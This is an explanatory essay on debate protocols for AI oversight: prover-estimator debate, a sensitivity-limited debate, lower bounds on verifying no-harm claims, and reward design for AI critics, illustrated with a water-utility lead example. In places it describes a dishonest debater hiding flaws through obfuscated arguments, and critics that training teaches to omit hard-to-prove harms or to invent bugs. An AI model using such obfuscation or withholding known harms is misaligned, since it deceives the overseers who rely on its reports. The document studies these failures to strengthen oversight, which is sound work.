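In the older form of recursive debate, the Critic picks the subclaim to dispute, and it would have a one in ten chance of picking the flawed one. If the Proposer can hide the flaw this way for six rounds, the Critic succeeds in one debate in a million, so anyone training AI systems this way would have to run about a million debates to see the flaw exposed once.

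In prover-estimator debate, the Critic can say that the plan is certainly harmful and still give each of the ten subclaims a 90 percent chance of being true. To stay consistent, it has to make these probabilities depend on each other. If it doubted each subclaim independently, all ten would come out true about 35 percent of the time, and the plan would then count as harmless under the rule. So the Critic takes the earlier draws into account, and if the first nine subclaims have come out true, it says that the tenth is certainly false.

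Assume that the next round is the last, so the Judge decides the subclaim that the Proposer picks. If the Proposer picks at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the one time it picks the false subclaim, so its average gain is zero. If it says "too high", the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero. It also gets no starting reward, because the Critic gave the no-harm claim no chance of being true.

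So the Proposer gains nothing by lying, even though nobody has found the false subclaim. If the Proposer hides the error again in another round, the Critic can divide its doubt among a hundred smaller subclaims, and each of its estimates will typically be off by only one percentage point.

If the Proposer knew where the harm was, it could pick an area it knew to be safe, say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, as when both are copies of one model, and that the Critic must in some sense know what the Proposer knows. If the Proposer is a stronger model, he expects it to find arguments that the Critic cannot defend against.

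### What the theorem guarantees

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves this in general as Theorem 6.1. Let *V* be the Proposer's total reward, *d* the number of rounds that involve a split, *A*(*x*) the Proposer's answer to the question *x*, and *L*(*x*) the right answer. The questions come from some distribution μ. The number ρ measures an argument's stability. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε. The revised proof of July 2026 gives these bounds:

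- Completeness: suppose that, for all but a small share γ of questions, the debaters can prove the right answer, and that the same holds for the argument's stability. Then there is an honest Proposer that earns, on all but a share 2γ of questions, an average of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the Critic does and however much it can compute.
- Soundness: for any Proposer and any η above zero, there is a Critic of limited size that keeps the Proposer's average reward over all questions to at most Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)]/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

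If ρ is 2 and *d* is 5, for example, an honest Proposer earns at least 1/64 on the questions that meet the conditions. A Proposer that answers 60 percent of questions correctly earns at most 0.6/64, plus η. Training on these rewards therefore favors correct answers, provided η is small compared with 1/64.

*Provable by the debaters* is a demanding condition because it requires a single strategy that, for nearly every question, correctly answers both the question and every subclaim that can come up at any level. The strategy must also be able to produce any piece of the underlying proof that the Judge asks to see. An honest Proposer that only half understood its argument could not meet this condition.

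The argument also has to be stable. Li and colleagues point out that one hidden mistake overturns an argument far more easily when every subclaim must hold than when a majority vote decides. The soundness half of the theorem requires neither stability nor answerable subclaims, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by choosing an argument that lacks both.

### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-authored the revised version, found and corrected the error. The original definition limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The corrected definition limits changes in *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true overall.

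The two can differ a lot when doubts are linked. Suppose five sound studies of corrosion support a claim, and a majority vote decides whether to accept it. If a Critic gives each study a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are wrong is less than 1 percent, and the conclusion is safe.

But the Critic can also say that studies always fail in threes. One time in six, three of the five fail together, and any three are equally likely. Each study still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion now fails one time in six. A Proposer that picks out a single study can show an error of only ten percentage points in the Critic's estimate.

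Once two of the studies have failed, this Critic says that a third will certainly fail, or already knows that it has. This changes a conditional probability by a large amount, so the original definition did not require arguments to withstand such a Critic. The corrected definition does, which makes the condition harder to meet.

### A Critic built with the answers in hand

To prove soundness, the paper has to show that a suitable Critic exists for every Proposer. The proof uses *indistinguishability*. Provisional answers are drawn from the Critic's probabilities, which can differ from the truth as long as the Proposer cannot, on average, tell these answers apart from the true ones. More precisely, for every test the Proposer could run, the average result on the Critic's answers has to be within some small δ of the average result on the true answers.

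If a thousand plans each have one harm in one of ten areas, and 400 of the harms come from pipes, a Critic that gives every area a 10 percent chance of harm will lose to a Proposer that has noticed the pattern. The Proposer can pick another area each time and say "too low". So the Critic has to give the pipes a 40 percent chance of harm, but it does not have to account for patterns too subtle for the Proposer to notice.

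The proof builds the Critic's probabilities for each round as follows:

1. Start by treating every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, within the Proposer's abilities, that separates the current estimates from the truth by at least δ.
3. If there is one, adjust the estimates slightly so that the test works less well, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

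The paper shows that the number of adjustments is at most a constant multiple of 2<sup>*q*</sup>/δ<sup>2</sup>. The finished Critic only has to apply the adjustments, so it needs limited computation, much of it spent consulting the Proposer's own strategy. That computation still grows exponentially with *q*. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations of answers, so the Proposer has to split each claim into only a few parts.

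However, nobody can carry out this construction, because step 2 compares the estimates with the true answers. The paper acknowledges that its algorithm "cannot be run", since finding those answers would take exponential computation. For the plans above, someone would have to know where each harm was before building the Critic. The proof shows that there is a modest Critic that would prevent a dishonest debater from being rewarded, but training would have to find a similar one without the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried to train debaters under this protocol with reinforcement learning.

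### Doubting a plan without naming the harm

Unlike a debate with a witness, prover-estimator debate can use the judgement of a debater that predicts a plan will go badly but can't say how. As the estimator, this debater can give the no-harm claim a low probability and spread its doubt over the areas the Proposer lists. If the Proposer has no better idea than the estimator of where the harm is, the Proposer gets very little reward for the false claim. Training would no longer reward an AI system for calling a suspicious plan harmless just because nobody could point to the problem.

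From this, the Aqueduct's managers would have learned that a capable Critic distrusted the plan, and perhaps seen a slightly higher probability of harm next to "pipes", but they would not have learned about the lead. They added orthophosphate in 2004 because they knew that lead was dissolving. With only a general doubt, they could have delayed the switch, which would have left people drinking more by-products, or gone ahead despite the doubt.

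The probabilities could at least suggest where to look. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the Critic to a code reviewer who often can't find the bug but can tell which parts of the program are likely to contain one, and can then ask for tests. An engineer who saw a 40 percent chance of harm next to "pipes" might have cut a few pipes open. But that search would be outside the protocol. Within the protocol, the Proposer decides where the debate goes next and has no particular reason to choose the area with the harm.

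The Critic also needs some evidence that a plan is bad. Suppose that 300 out of every 1,000 plans are harmful and neither debater can tell which. The Critic's best estimate is that each plan has a 70 percent chance of being harmless. A Proposer that calls every plan harmless then receives the starting reward 70 percent of the time, whether or not the plan is harmful. This agrees with the theorem, because the Proposer is right about 70 percent of the questions and receives 70 percent of the full reward. If the chloramine plan had been one of the 300, the false claim about it would have been rewarded as often as a true one.

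The theorem is about averages over μ, and the paper states that it does not prove that the Judge can tell who is right on every question. If a Proposer is right about 990 plans out of 1,000, its average reward can be close to the maximum, even if the ten exceptions are all plans with an unfamiliar kind of harm. Someone who has to approve one plan can't tell from that average whether it is among the ten.

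The theorem also requires a checkable proof of either answer, but generally the only way to prove that a plan does no harm is to go through every possible account. Applying the theorem to side effects therefore requires either restricting it to plans with a short proof of harmlessness or finding a new kind of proof.

Provability still requires a debater to find the harm. A Critic that claims the plan does harm takes the role of the prover, and to be sure of winning, it must be able to produce any piece of the proof on request. The proof includes the account of the harm, so a Critic that meets this condition can already name the harm.

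### Beth Barnes's reservations

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes called the technical work impressive but wrote that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change it. The revised version keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

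Jacob Pfau, who wrote the safety case sketch with Irving and others, asked Barnes why the result should not change people's minds. He wondered whether she already saw obfuscation as a completeness problem or doubted that the small Critics in the proof would matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A Judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original post had asked for a way to tell such arguments from honest ones that look the same. She did not think the new protocol solved the post's examples.

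The paper concedes that the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so the protocol rejects both. An honest debater that knows a plan is harmless can therefore lose because its only argument is unstable. Irving and his co-authors describe this as erring on the side of safety.

Barnes sees two ways forward. The first is that obfuscated arguments turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, an AI system that learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may interpret a sentence correctly and still have no compact argument for its interpretation. The second is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. If they would have, their failure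 to find one is good evidence for the argument.

Irving agreed with her and said that he and his colleagues hoped to see more experiments with human debaters and to build collections of questions designed to provoke obfuscation. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes suggested using well-trained judges who spend a long time on each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably, which is a much higher standard than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

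Another reader asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the paper's definition, as she understood it before the correction, excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The Proposer's area-by-area argument for a no-harm claim is of this kind, because it fails if even one area has serious harm.

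## Why a no-harm claim can cost a full search

Suppose everyone accepts a list of the areas where a plan could do serious harm, leaving aside whether the list is complete. The plan's Proposer says that all the areas are safe, and nobody knows of a problem in any of them. The number of areas somebody has to check before the Judge can believe the Proposer depends on how easily a few hidden mistakes could overturn that conclusion.

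### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

Complexity theorists measure this with a number called *fractional block sensitivity*. Suppose a debater has split a claim into subclaims, each with an answer, and a rule combines the answers into a conclusion. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, would reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. Reversing any ten of those 40 leaves only 30 in support, so any ten supporting studies form a sensitive block.

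Fractional block sensitivity is roughly the number of separate ways to overturn the conclusion. The 40 supporting studies divide into four groups of ten, and each group could overturn the majority without help from the others, so the number is at least 4. Formally, it is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum within fixed limits. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more, and the aim is to

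maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, provided that Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

The condition prevents double counting. Blocks may share a subclaim, but the weights of all the blocks that contain it must add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution. In the dual, each subclaim *i* gets a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more, and the aim is to

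minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, provided that Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

For the 60 studies, a weight of one tenth on each of the 40 supporting studies is enough, because every sensitive block contains at least ten of them. These weights add up to 4, so the fractional block sensitivity is exactly 4.

A Critic can also use the dual weights to decide which studies to check. If the claim about the studies is false, correcting the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, which carries at least 1 of the total weight of 4. So a Critic that picks one of the 40 supporting studies at random has at least a one in four chance of picking one that does not really support the claim.

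The stability number ρ in prover-estimator debate limits how much errors in the subclaims can grow in the conclusion. If a random ten of the 40 studies fail together each time, each study fails a quarter of the time but the conclusion always fails, so ρ must be at least 4. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an argument meets the stability condition for a given ρ exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

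A narrower majority is more sensitive to individual studies. If only 50 out of 99 studies support a claim, reversing any one of the 50 overturns it, so the Critic has to check all 50, as Li and colleagues note.

### The same measure for harm and no-harm claims

Now suppose the list contains *q* areas and a plan is harmless only if all of them are safe. The Proposer says they are. A single harmful area would make this claim false, so each area is a sensitive block by itself. These *q* separate blocks give a fractional block sensitivity of *q*.

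By contrast, the claim that some area is harmful has only one sensitive block when exactly one area is harmful. If that area is the pipes, overturning the claim requires reversing the answer about the pipes and leaving every other answer alone, since reversing another answer would make another area harmful. There is still only one sensitive block if several areas are harmful, because overturning the claim then requires reversing all of those answers together.

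The two claims are opposite answers to the question "Is any area harmful?" A yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a no has a sensitivity of *q*. Asking "Is every area safe?" instead does not help, because it only swaps which answer is yes and which is no.

Checking a harm claim still takes some work once its Proposer has named the area. The twelve-step argument about lead fails if any step fails, so it has a sensitivity of 12. The difficulty of checking a harm claim thus depends on the length of the argument, whereas for a no-harm claim it depends on the number of places where a harm could be.

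### A debate with a limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol around this measure. The organisers choose a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of rounds *d*. The debate then goes as follows:

1. The Proposer answers the question.
2. The Proposer splits the question into *q* subclaims and answers each one. It loses if the agreed rule does not turn these answers into the answer it has already given.
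3. The Critic solves the dual linear program for the split. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the Proposer loses.
4. Otherwise, the Critic picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights.
5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim. After *d* splits, they have a leaf question, which the Judge puts to the Oracle. The Proposer wins if the Oracle gives the same answer as it did.

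Whenever the Proposer is wrong about the current claim, its wrong answers to the subclaims form a sensitive block, so the Critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which answers are false. If the original claim is wrong, the Proposer therefore loses after *d* rounds with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. An honest Proposer always wins if it can answer every subclaim and keep every split within the limit. The organisers can therefore repeat the debate many times and reject the claim if the Proposer ever loses.

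This improves on prover-estimator debate for someone who has to approve a particular plan, because the guarantee holds for each question separately and the Critic can follow the same honest strategy against any Proposer.

The limit on sensitivity is a problem for no-harm claims. If ρ is below *q*, the Proposer of a harmless plan loses as soon as it splits the claim into areas. If the organisers raise ρ to *q*, that Proposer can win, but a lying Proposer may lose only once in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> debates.

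### Twenty areas split three times

Suppose the Proposer divides the no-harm claim into 20 areas, each area into 20 parts, and each part into 20 leaf questions. That makes 8,000 leaf questions. If only one of them conceals a harm, each debate has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching it. The organisers would have to run about 24,000 debates for a 95 percent chance of finding the harm. Each debate uses one answer from the Oracle, so it would be quicker to ask the Oracle all 8,000 questions directly.

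If each split had a sensitivity of 4 instead of 20, the chance would be at least 1 in 4<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would then be enough.

The organisers could get from 20 to 4 by changing the rule so that an area fails only if at least five of its 20 parts fail, and applying the same rule at the other two levels. The overall no-harm claim is then false only if there are harms hidden in at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 of the leaf questions, or one in 64. The Critic succeeds more often because there are more harms to find.

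The gap widens with further splits. Ten successive splits into 20 parts each give about ten trillion leaf questions, whereas 4<sup>10</sup> is only about a million. An AI Critic that predicts human answers might get through 8,000 leaf questions quickly, but ten trillion would take far longer. If each question needed a laboratory test, even 8,000 would be too many for most plans.

### Why a cleverer method would not help

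The debaters in this protocol search at random. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this if it learns about the leaf questions only by putting them to the Oracle.

For the proof, Li and colleagues combine the Critic and the Judge into a single honest checker. They let it see the whole tree of subclaims from the start, talk to the Proposer for as long as it likes, and choose each question based on earlier answers. They show that if every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the checker asks at most *m* questions, then changing the answers to some leaf questions can turn the overall claim from true to false while changing the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m* · ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

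The reason is easiest to see for a no-harm claim:

1. Let the checker examine a plan that really is harmless. For each of the 8,000 leaf questions, there is some probability that the checker asks it, and these probabilities add up to at most *m*.
2. At least one leaf question therefore has a probability of at most *m*/8,000.
3. Now imagine a second plan that does harm at that leaf and is otherwise the same. Unless the checker happens to ask that question, it gets exactly the same answers as before and reaches the same verdict.

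With 400 questions, the checker's chances of accepting the two plans differ by at most five percentage points. To be right about each plan at least 95 percent of the time, the checker would need at least 7,200 questions. If each split had a sensitivity of 4, the minimum would be 58.

The bound excludes nothing for a harm claim with a sensitivity of 1, because a single question can settle the claim if the Proposer has said which question to ask.

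### The Judge's time and the Critic's time

The lower bound applies to the total number of questions that the Critic and the Judge ask, but the Judge can ask far fewer. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate would work on the same tree and reduce the Judge's Oracle queries to one. In the example, the Critic would go through all 8,000 leaf questions and name the one that conceals a harm, and the Judge would check that one.

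Once somebody has answered all the leaf questions, combining the answers takes 7,999 elementary steps. By the formula for debate query complexity, the Judge then needs to read only about 16 bits. It would be hard to prove that other practical questions require much more, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a proof that some question in P needs more than log *n* + 6 bits would beat the best known lower bounds for the size of logical circuits.

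The Critic, however, has to search the whole tree, which takes time of order *q*<sup>*d*</sup>. Li and colleagues consider this infeasible in most cases. This is consistent with the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the honest debater's time is polynomial in the length of the full check, because a full check of a no-harm claim covers every leaf question. Since the Critic's search is the bottleneck, more or better judges would not greatly reduce the time needed to establish a no-harm claim.

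### Proofs from a single AI system

If the Judge has so little to do, one might ask whether a second debater is needed at all. Chen and colleagues construct proofs that a single AI system can give to a Judge, provided that the computation is *robust*. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the Oracle's answers are changed. One of their protocols works like this:

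1. The system writes down every question that the computation puts to the Oracle, along with the answers. It sends the Judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so that it cannot alter the list later.
2. Using a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, it proves that the answers on the list lead to the verdict it claims.
3. The Judge picks 2/ε entries on the list at random. The system reveals them, and the Judge puts those questions to the Oracle.

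If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the Judge's spot checks find no wrong answer is at most 14 percent. When ε is one percent, the Judge makes 200 checks, however long the list is.

A no-harm claim is barely robust, because changing one of the 8,000 answers can reverse the verdict. This means ε has to be below 1/8,000, and the Judge would have to make more than 16,000 spot checks.

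Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it does not shorten the search for a harm that shows up in only one place. If the Judge asks five experts each of the 8,000 questions, changing three of the 40,000 answers can reverse the verdict, and three in 40,000 is an even smaller fraction than one in 8,000.

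Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. However, low sensitivity does not guarantee robustness. For example, the harm claim "some area is harmful" has a sensitivity of 1 when only the pipes are harmful, yet changing the one answer about the pipes overturns it. Random spot checks would probably miss the pipes, but an AI system that knows about the problem can tell the Judge to look there. If one answer from the Oracle is enough to confirm the harm, no second debater is needed.

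### What a lone system cannot prove cheaply

Chen and colleagues had to stick to special cases because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no general method exists. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the computation behind that proof as a large table. Each row is a candidate drug molecule, each of the *m* columns is a laboratory test, and the results are random. The AI system claims that some molecule passes every test.

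The system can name the molecule, but passing some tests gives no information about the others, so the Judge needs nearly *m* tests. According to Chiesa and colleagues, this is true even if the Judge and the system exchange many messages, and even if the Judge only has to guard against cheats with limited computing time.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose a method without a Critic, in which the Oracle digitally signs every answer. A laboratory would sign each report, and the AI system would prove to the Judge that it holds a genuine signed report for every question. The method does not need a robust computation either, but the Judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results.

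To support a no-harm claim with signed reports, the laboratory would first have to carry out 8,000 tests. The system could then collect the 8,000 reports, all with the result "safe", and the Judge could quickly confirm that the set was complete.

The other special case that Chen and colleagues cover is similar. When the Oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, the Judge needs only one query, and the computation does not have to be robust. They note that any database can be encoded in this form. An AI system could therefore prove that no record in a utility's database shows a high lead level, and the Judge would look up only one value in the encoded version. The system would still have to go through all the records, and the database would not include any harm that nobody had measured.

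### A Critic that understands causes

The strongest reason to doubt that a full search is necessary is that the consequences of a real plan are connected. The lower bound relies on two plans that differ at only one leaf. With a real plan, a capable Critic could use one fact about the pipes to answer many of the 8,000 questions, and a chemist could rule out others without asking anyone. If that eliminated 7,600 of them, 400 would be left to search.

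Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies only when human judgement is a black box, and that debate protocols can go further only by relaxing this assumption. They doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted to do so. But many questions about side effects involve things like pipes and chemicals, and people know a good deal about how those work. The black-box assumption is therefore easier to challenge for side effects than for questions of taste or value.

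Because the bound still limits such a Critic, any shortcut has to come from knowledge of how the leaf questions are connected. A no-harm claim established with a shortcut is only as reliable as that knowledge. In October 2000, a Critic that narrowed its search using the standard theory of Pb(II) crusts would have excluded the question of what happens to lead dioxide when the disinfectant changes. It could then have searched the remaining 400 questions perfectly and found no harm.

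### Leaf questions that overlap

The lower bound also assumes that no two leaf questions are the same. Li and colleagues explain that the bound would fail without this assumption, because a tree with the same question at every leaf needs only one answer.

In a real plan, some questions would recur. "Does the crust in the pipes contain lead dioxide?" might come up under drinking water, children's health and the cost of repairs. If the 8,000 leaves contained only 500 different questions, 500 answers would settle the no-harm claim, and the lower bound would apply to 500 questions instead of 8,000.

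A single harm can also make the answers to many different questions wrong. Suppose the release of lead would make the Proposer's answers wrong at 400 of the 8,000 leaves, because it affects many neighbourhoods and groups of people. Each debate then has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching one of those leaves, and about 60 debates give a 95 percent chance of finding the problem. Random search works well for harms this widespread. But a harm confined to a small group, such as patients on dialysis, might appear at only one or two leaves, and finding it could take nearly the full search.

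### Tolerating some harm

Organisers can also reduce the sensitivity by having the Proposer defend a weaker claim, such as "at most 20 of the 100 areas are harmed" instead of "none of the 100 areas is harmed". If the Proposer answers that each area is unharmed, at least 21 of those answers must be wrong for the weaker claim to be false. The sensitivity therefore falls from 100 to 100/21, or about 4.8. If the claim is false, a Critic that picks an area at random has at least a 21 percent chance of finding a harm.

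This works well only for plans that harm far fewer areas than the limit allows. If the Proposer admits that 10 areas are harmed, it would take 11 more among the remaining 90 to break the limit, so the sensitivity is 90/11, or about 8.2. If it admits to 20, any one of the other 80 would break the limit, so the sensitivity is 80.

Tolerance also builds up from one split to the next. In the earlier example with three splits, up to four of the 20 parts could fail at each level. The no-harm claim could then count as true even with harm at 3,904 of the 8,000 leaf questions, almost half, because only 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 would need to be safe.

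People may accept this kind of rule for minor harms such as roadworks or a change in taste, but it does not protect against a single catastrophe. If the list had one entry for lead in drinking water, the chloramine switch would have passed a rule that allowed 20 harmed areas, as long as it did little harm elsewhere.

The organisers could give lead more weight, so that harm in that area alone would be enough to reject the plan. But lead would then be a sensitive block by itself. In general, the sensitivity of a no-harm claim is at least the number of areas where harm would be enough on its own to reject the plan.

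A mixed rule can still save a lot of work. Suppose harm to any one of five areas out of 100 could be catastrophic, so the plan fails if it harms any of those five or at least 20 of the other 95. The dual weights are 1 for each of the five areas and one twentieth for each of the others, for a total of 9.75. The Critic would pick each of the five about 10 percent of the time, and the sensitivity would be less than a tenth of what it is when every area has to be safe.

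Somebody has to choose the five areas in advance. In October 2000, lead would probably have been one of them, because the utility already had to test for it. A harm that nobody had recognised as catastrophic would have been among the other 95, where the rule allows up to 19 harmed areas.

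## Whether training rewards a critic for searching

Some AI systems could search thousands of leaf questions for a hidden harm, but a system will learn to do so only if training rewards the search. The theorems prove that a good strategy exists. To teach a debater that strategy, developers would probably use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

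### What a single win pays for

Suppose a Critic earns 1 for winning a debate and 0 for losing it. In October 2000, it might have beaten the chloramine plan by pointing out the danger to dialysis patients, which the Judge could have looked up. It would have earned nothing more by reporting the lead contamination as well, or instead, even though the lead affected far more people. If the Judge was 99 percent likely to accept the dialysis argument and 60 percent likely to accept the lead argument, training would have taught the Critic to leave the lead out.

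The organisers could have the Proposer fix each harm and then hold a new debate on the revised plan. Once the plan included a warning to dialysis clinics, the Critic would need a different harm to win, so it would have a reason to look for a second and a third. But the Critic would raise the harms that were easiest to prove first, and the organisers might run out of time before it raised a grave one.

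When harms are rare, training gives the Critic little incentive to search for them. If one plan in 1,000 has an unfamiliar kind of harm and a long search would always find it, the search raises the Critic's average reward by only 0.001. A small penalty for computing time would cancel that gain. Reinforcement learning also rewards only what a model tries, so a Critic that never mentions pipe crusts during training never learns that mentioning them can raise its reward.

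### Paying for each confirmed harm

The organisers could instead reward the Critic for every harm that the Judge confirms. The Critic would then have a reason to continue after its first success, but also a reason to prefer harms that are easy to find. Suppose it can either investigate the crust, with a 20 percent chance of a confirmed finding about lead, or spend the same time writing up four trivial harms that the Judge is certain to confirm, such as extra work for plumbers. If every harm earns 1 point, the trivial harms earn 4 and the investigation earns 0.2 on average. The investigation earns more on average only if the lead finding is worth more than 20 times as much as a trivial harm. The Judge can set such weights because it grades each harm after hearing about it.

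Training must also penalize false alarms. If a confirmed harm adds *w* to the Critic's reward and a rejected one subtracts *c*, the Critic gains on average by reporting any harm whose chance of confirmation is above *c*/(*w* + *c*). When both are 1, the threshold is one half, and the Critic doesn't report a harm that it considers 20 percent likely. When *w* is 20 and *c* is still 1, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. The Critic then reports that harm, but also other grave possibilities that are nearly always false.

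*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a similar reward to train a model to find bugs in short programs. The model earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, a set amount *r* for an input that makes a buggy program fail, and nothing otherwise. If *r* is 1, the model should claim a bug only when it has at least a 30 percent chance of producing such an input. Half the training programs are correct, so the model does not learn to call everything buggy. Before training, it called 62 percent of the buggy programs buggy and 71 percent of the correct ones correct. A computer settles each claim by running the program alongside a correct version. Plans have no correct version to run, so the Judge has to settle claims about them by argument or experiment.

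This trade-off is between *recall*, the share of real flaws that a critic finds, and *precision*, the share of its reported flaws that are real. *PreciseCoder* (2026) found that models trained only to make programs pass their tests learn to invent bugs in correct code. A reward for verified precision and recall countered this without lowering the share of programs that passed.

Commercial developers have their own reasons to favour precision. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI tuned its code reviewer for precision over recall because false alarms made developers trust it less. OpenAI's own developers change their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. A critic tuned this way will tend to withhold doubtful warnings, as a warning about lead would have been in October 2000.

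### Learning what convinces an unknown Judge

Lechner and colleagues model debaters that argue over one question after another and have to learn what convinces the Judge. The debaters know a set of possible Judges but not which one they face, and they never see the right answers. A wrong answer counts as a mistake by the Proposer even if the Proposer wins the debate.

In one example, the Proposer and Critic debate the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and the Proposer has two possible arguments. The sound argument leads the Judge to the right answer whatever the Critic replies, while the verdict on the weak one depends on the Critic's reply. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Critic objects, the Proposer loses and tries something else, making at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average. If the Critic agrees with the wrong answer,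 the Proposer wins and repeats the same answer and argument forever.

Even a Critic rewarded for winning can have no incentive to object if strategies are rated by their worst case, as Lechner and colleagues rate them. The Critic's worst case is a Proposer that always has an irrefutable argument. Every Critic loses every debate against such a Proposer, so all strategies count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only *regret*, the Critic's losses in debates it could have won. Ordinary training rewards average results, which would usually favour a Critic that objects, so the example is mainly a warning about worst-case measures.

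Another example compares opposed debaters with cooperating ones. One question can recur, and the Judge always answers it correctly whatever the debaters say. All other questions are new, and the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments is safe. Against a Critic that always objects, the Proposer loses half of the debates on new questions however well it plays. So no Proposer has a better worst case than one that also guesses at random on the recurring question. If that question comes up 100 times, this Proposer answers it wrongly about 50 times. Cooperating debaters that try to minimise mistakes would learn the answer from the first verdict and be wrong at most once.

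Lechner and colleagues say that opposed debaters cannot learn in such cases, but their proof shows only that opposed debaters can meet the regret standard without learning. An opposed Proposer could also learn from the first verdict and would then lose fewer debates.

They suggest that training debaters to cooperate may be promising. However, they assume that cooperating debaters aim for right answers, and a developer who never sees the right answers cannot directly reward debaters for giving them. Irving and colleagues made debaters compete so that no one would have to assume the debaters had good intentions.

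### What misjudged debates cost

Lechner and colleagues also allow the Judge to get some debates wrong. Let *d* be the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee with a reliable Judge and no random choices. If the Judge may get *k* debates wrong, there are sets of possible Judges for which every strategy makes on the order of *dk* mistakes.

The example in the proof works like a search for side effects. There are 4*d* candidate harms, and either none or exactly one convinces the Judge. Each debate has room for two candidates, so if *d* is 10, the debaters need 20 debates to raise all 40. They do not know the right answer until they find the harm or finish the list, so they alternate between yes and no and are wrong 10 times.

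Now suppose the Judge wrongly rejects the real harm the first five times it comes up. To be sure of finding it, the debaters have to raise every candidate six times, which takes 120 debates. They are wrong in 60 of them, so the five misjudged debates cause 50 extra mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is told an answer after every round, each false answer it is given eventually adds only about one mistake. Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any set of Judges.

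On the 200-bit question, *d* would be about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup> if any of the 3 × 10<sup>60</sup> accounts could be the one that passes. The debaters could then make that many mistakes even with a perfect Judge.

Misjudged debates can also make learning impossible. Suppose the right answer is the same for every question, and the Judge reaches it three times in four when the debaters argue at random. Debaters who follow the majority of past verdicts then make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the Judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the debates, exactly half of the verdicts are right, and the debaters can't learn the right answer from them. In 300 debates, they then make about 150 mistakes, although only about 100 debates were misjudged in this way.

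These errors still leave some verdicts correct. But a Judge in 2000 who firmly believed that lead pipes carry Pb(II) crusts would have rejected the argument about lead dioxide every time, so training would have taught the Critic to stop making it.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested whether language models learn from the rewards in prover-estimator debate, in which the Critic only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. They used QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The more capable models GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human Oracle.

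Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, very small by current standards, and later runs used models with three billion and eight billion. The Critic trained on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between its stated probability and the Oracle's answer, counted as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and a Critic that always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Proposer trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

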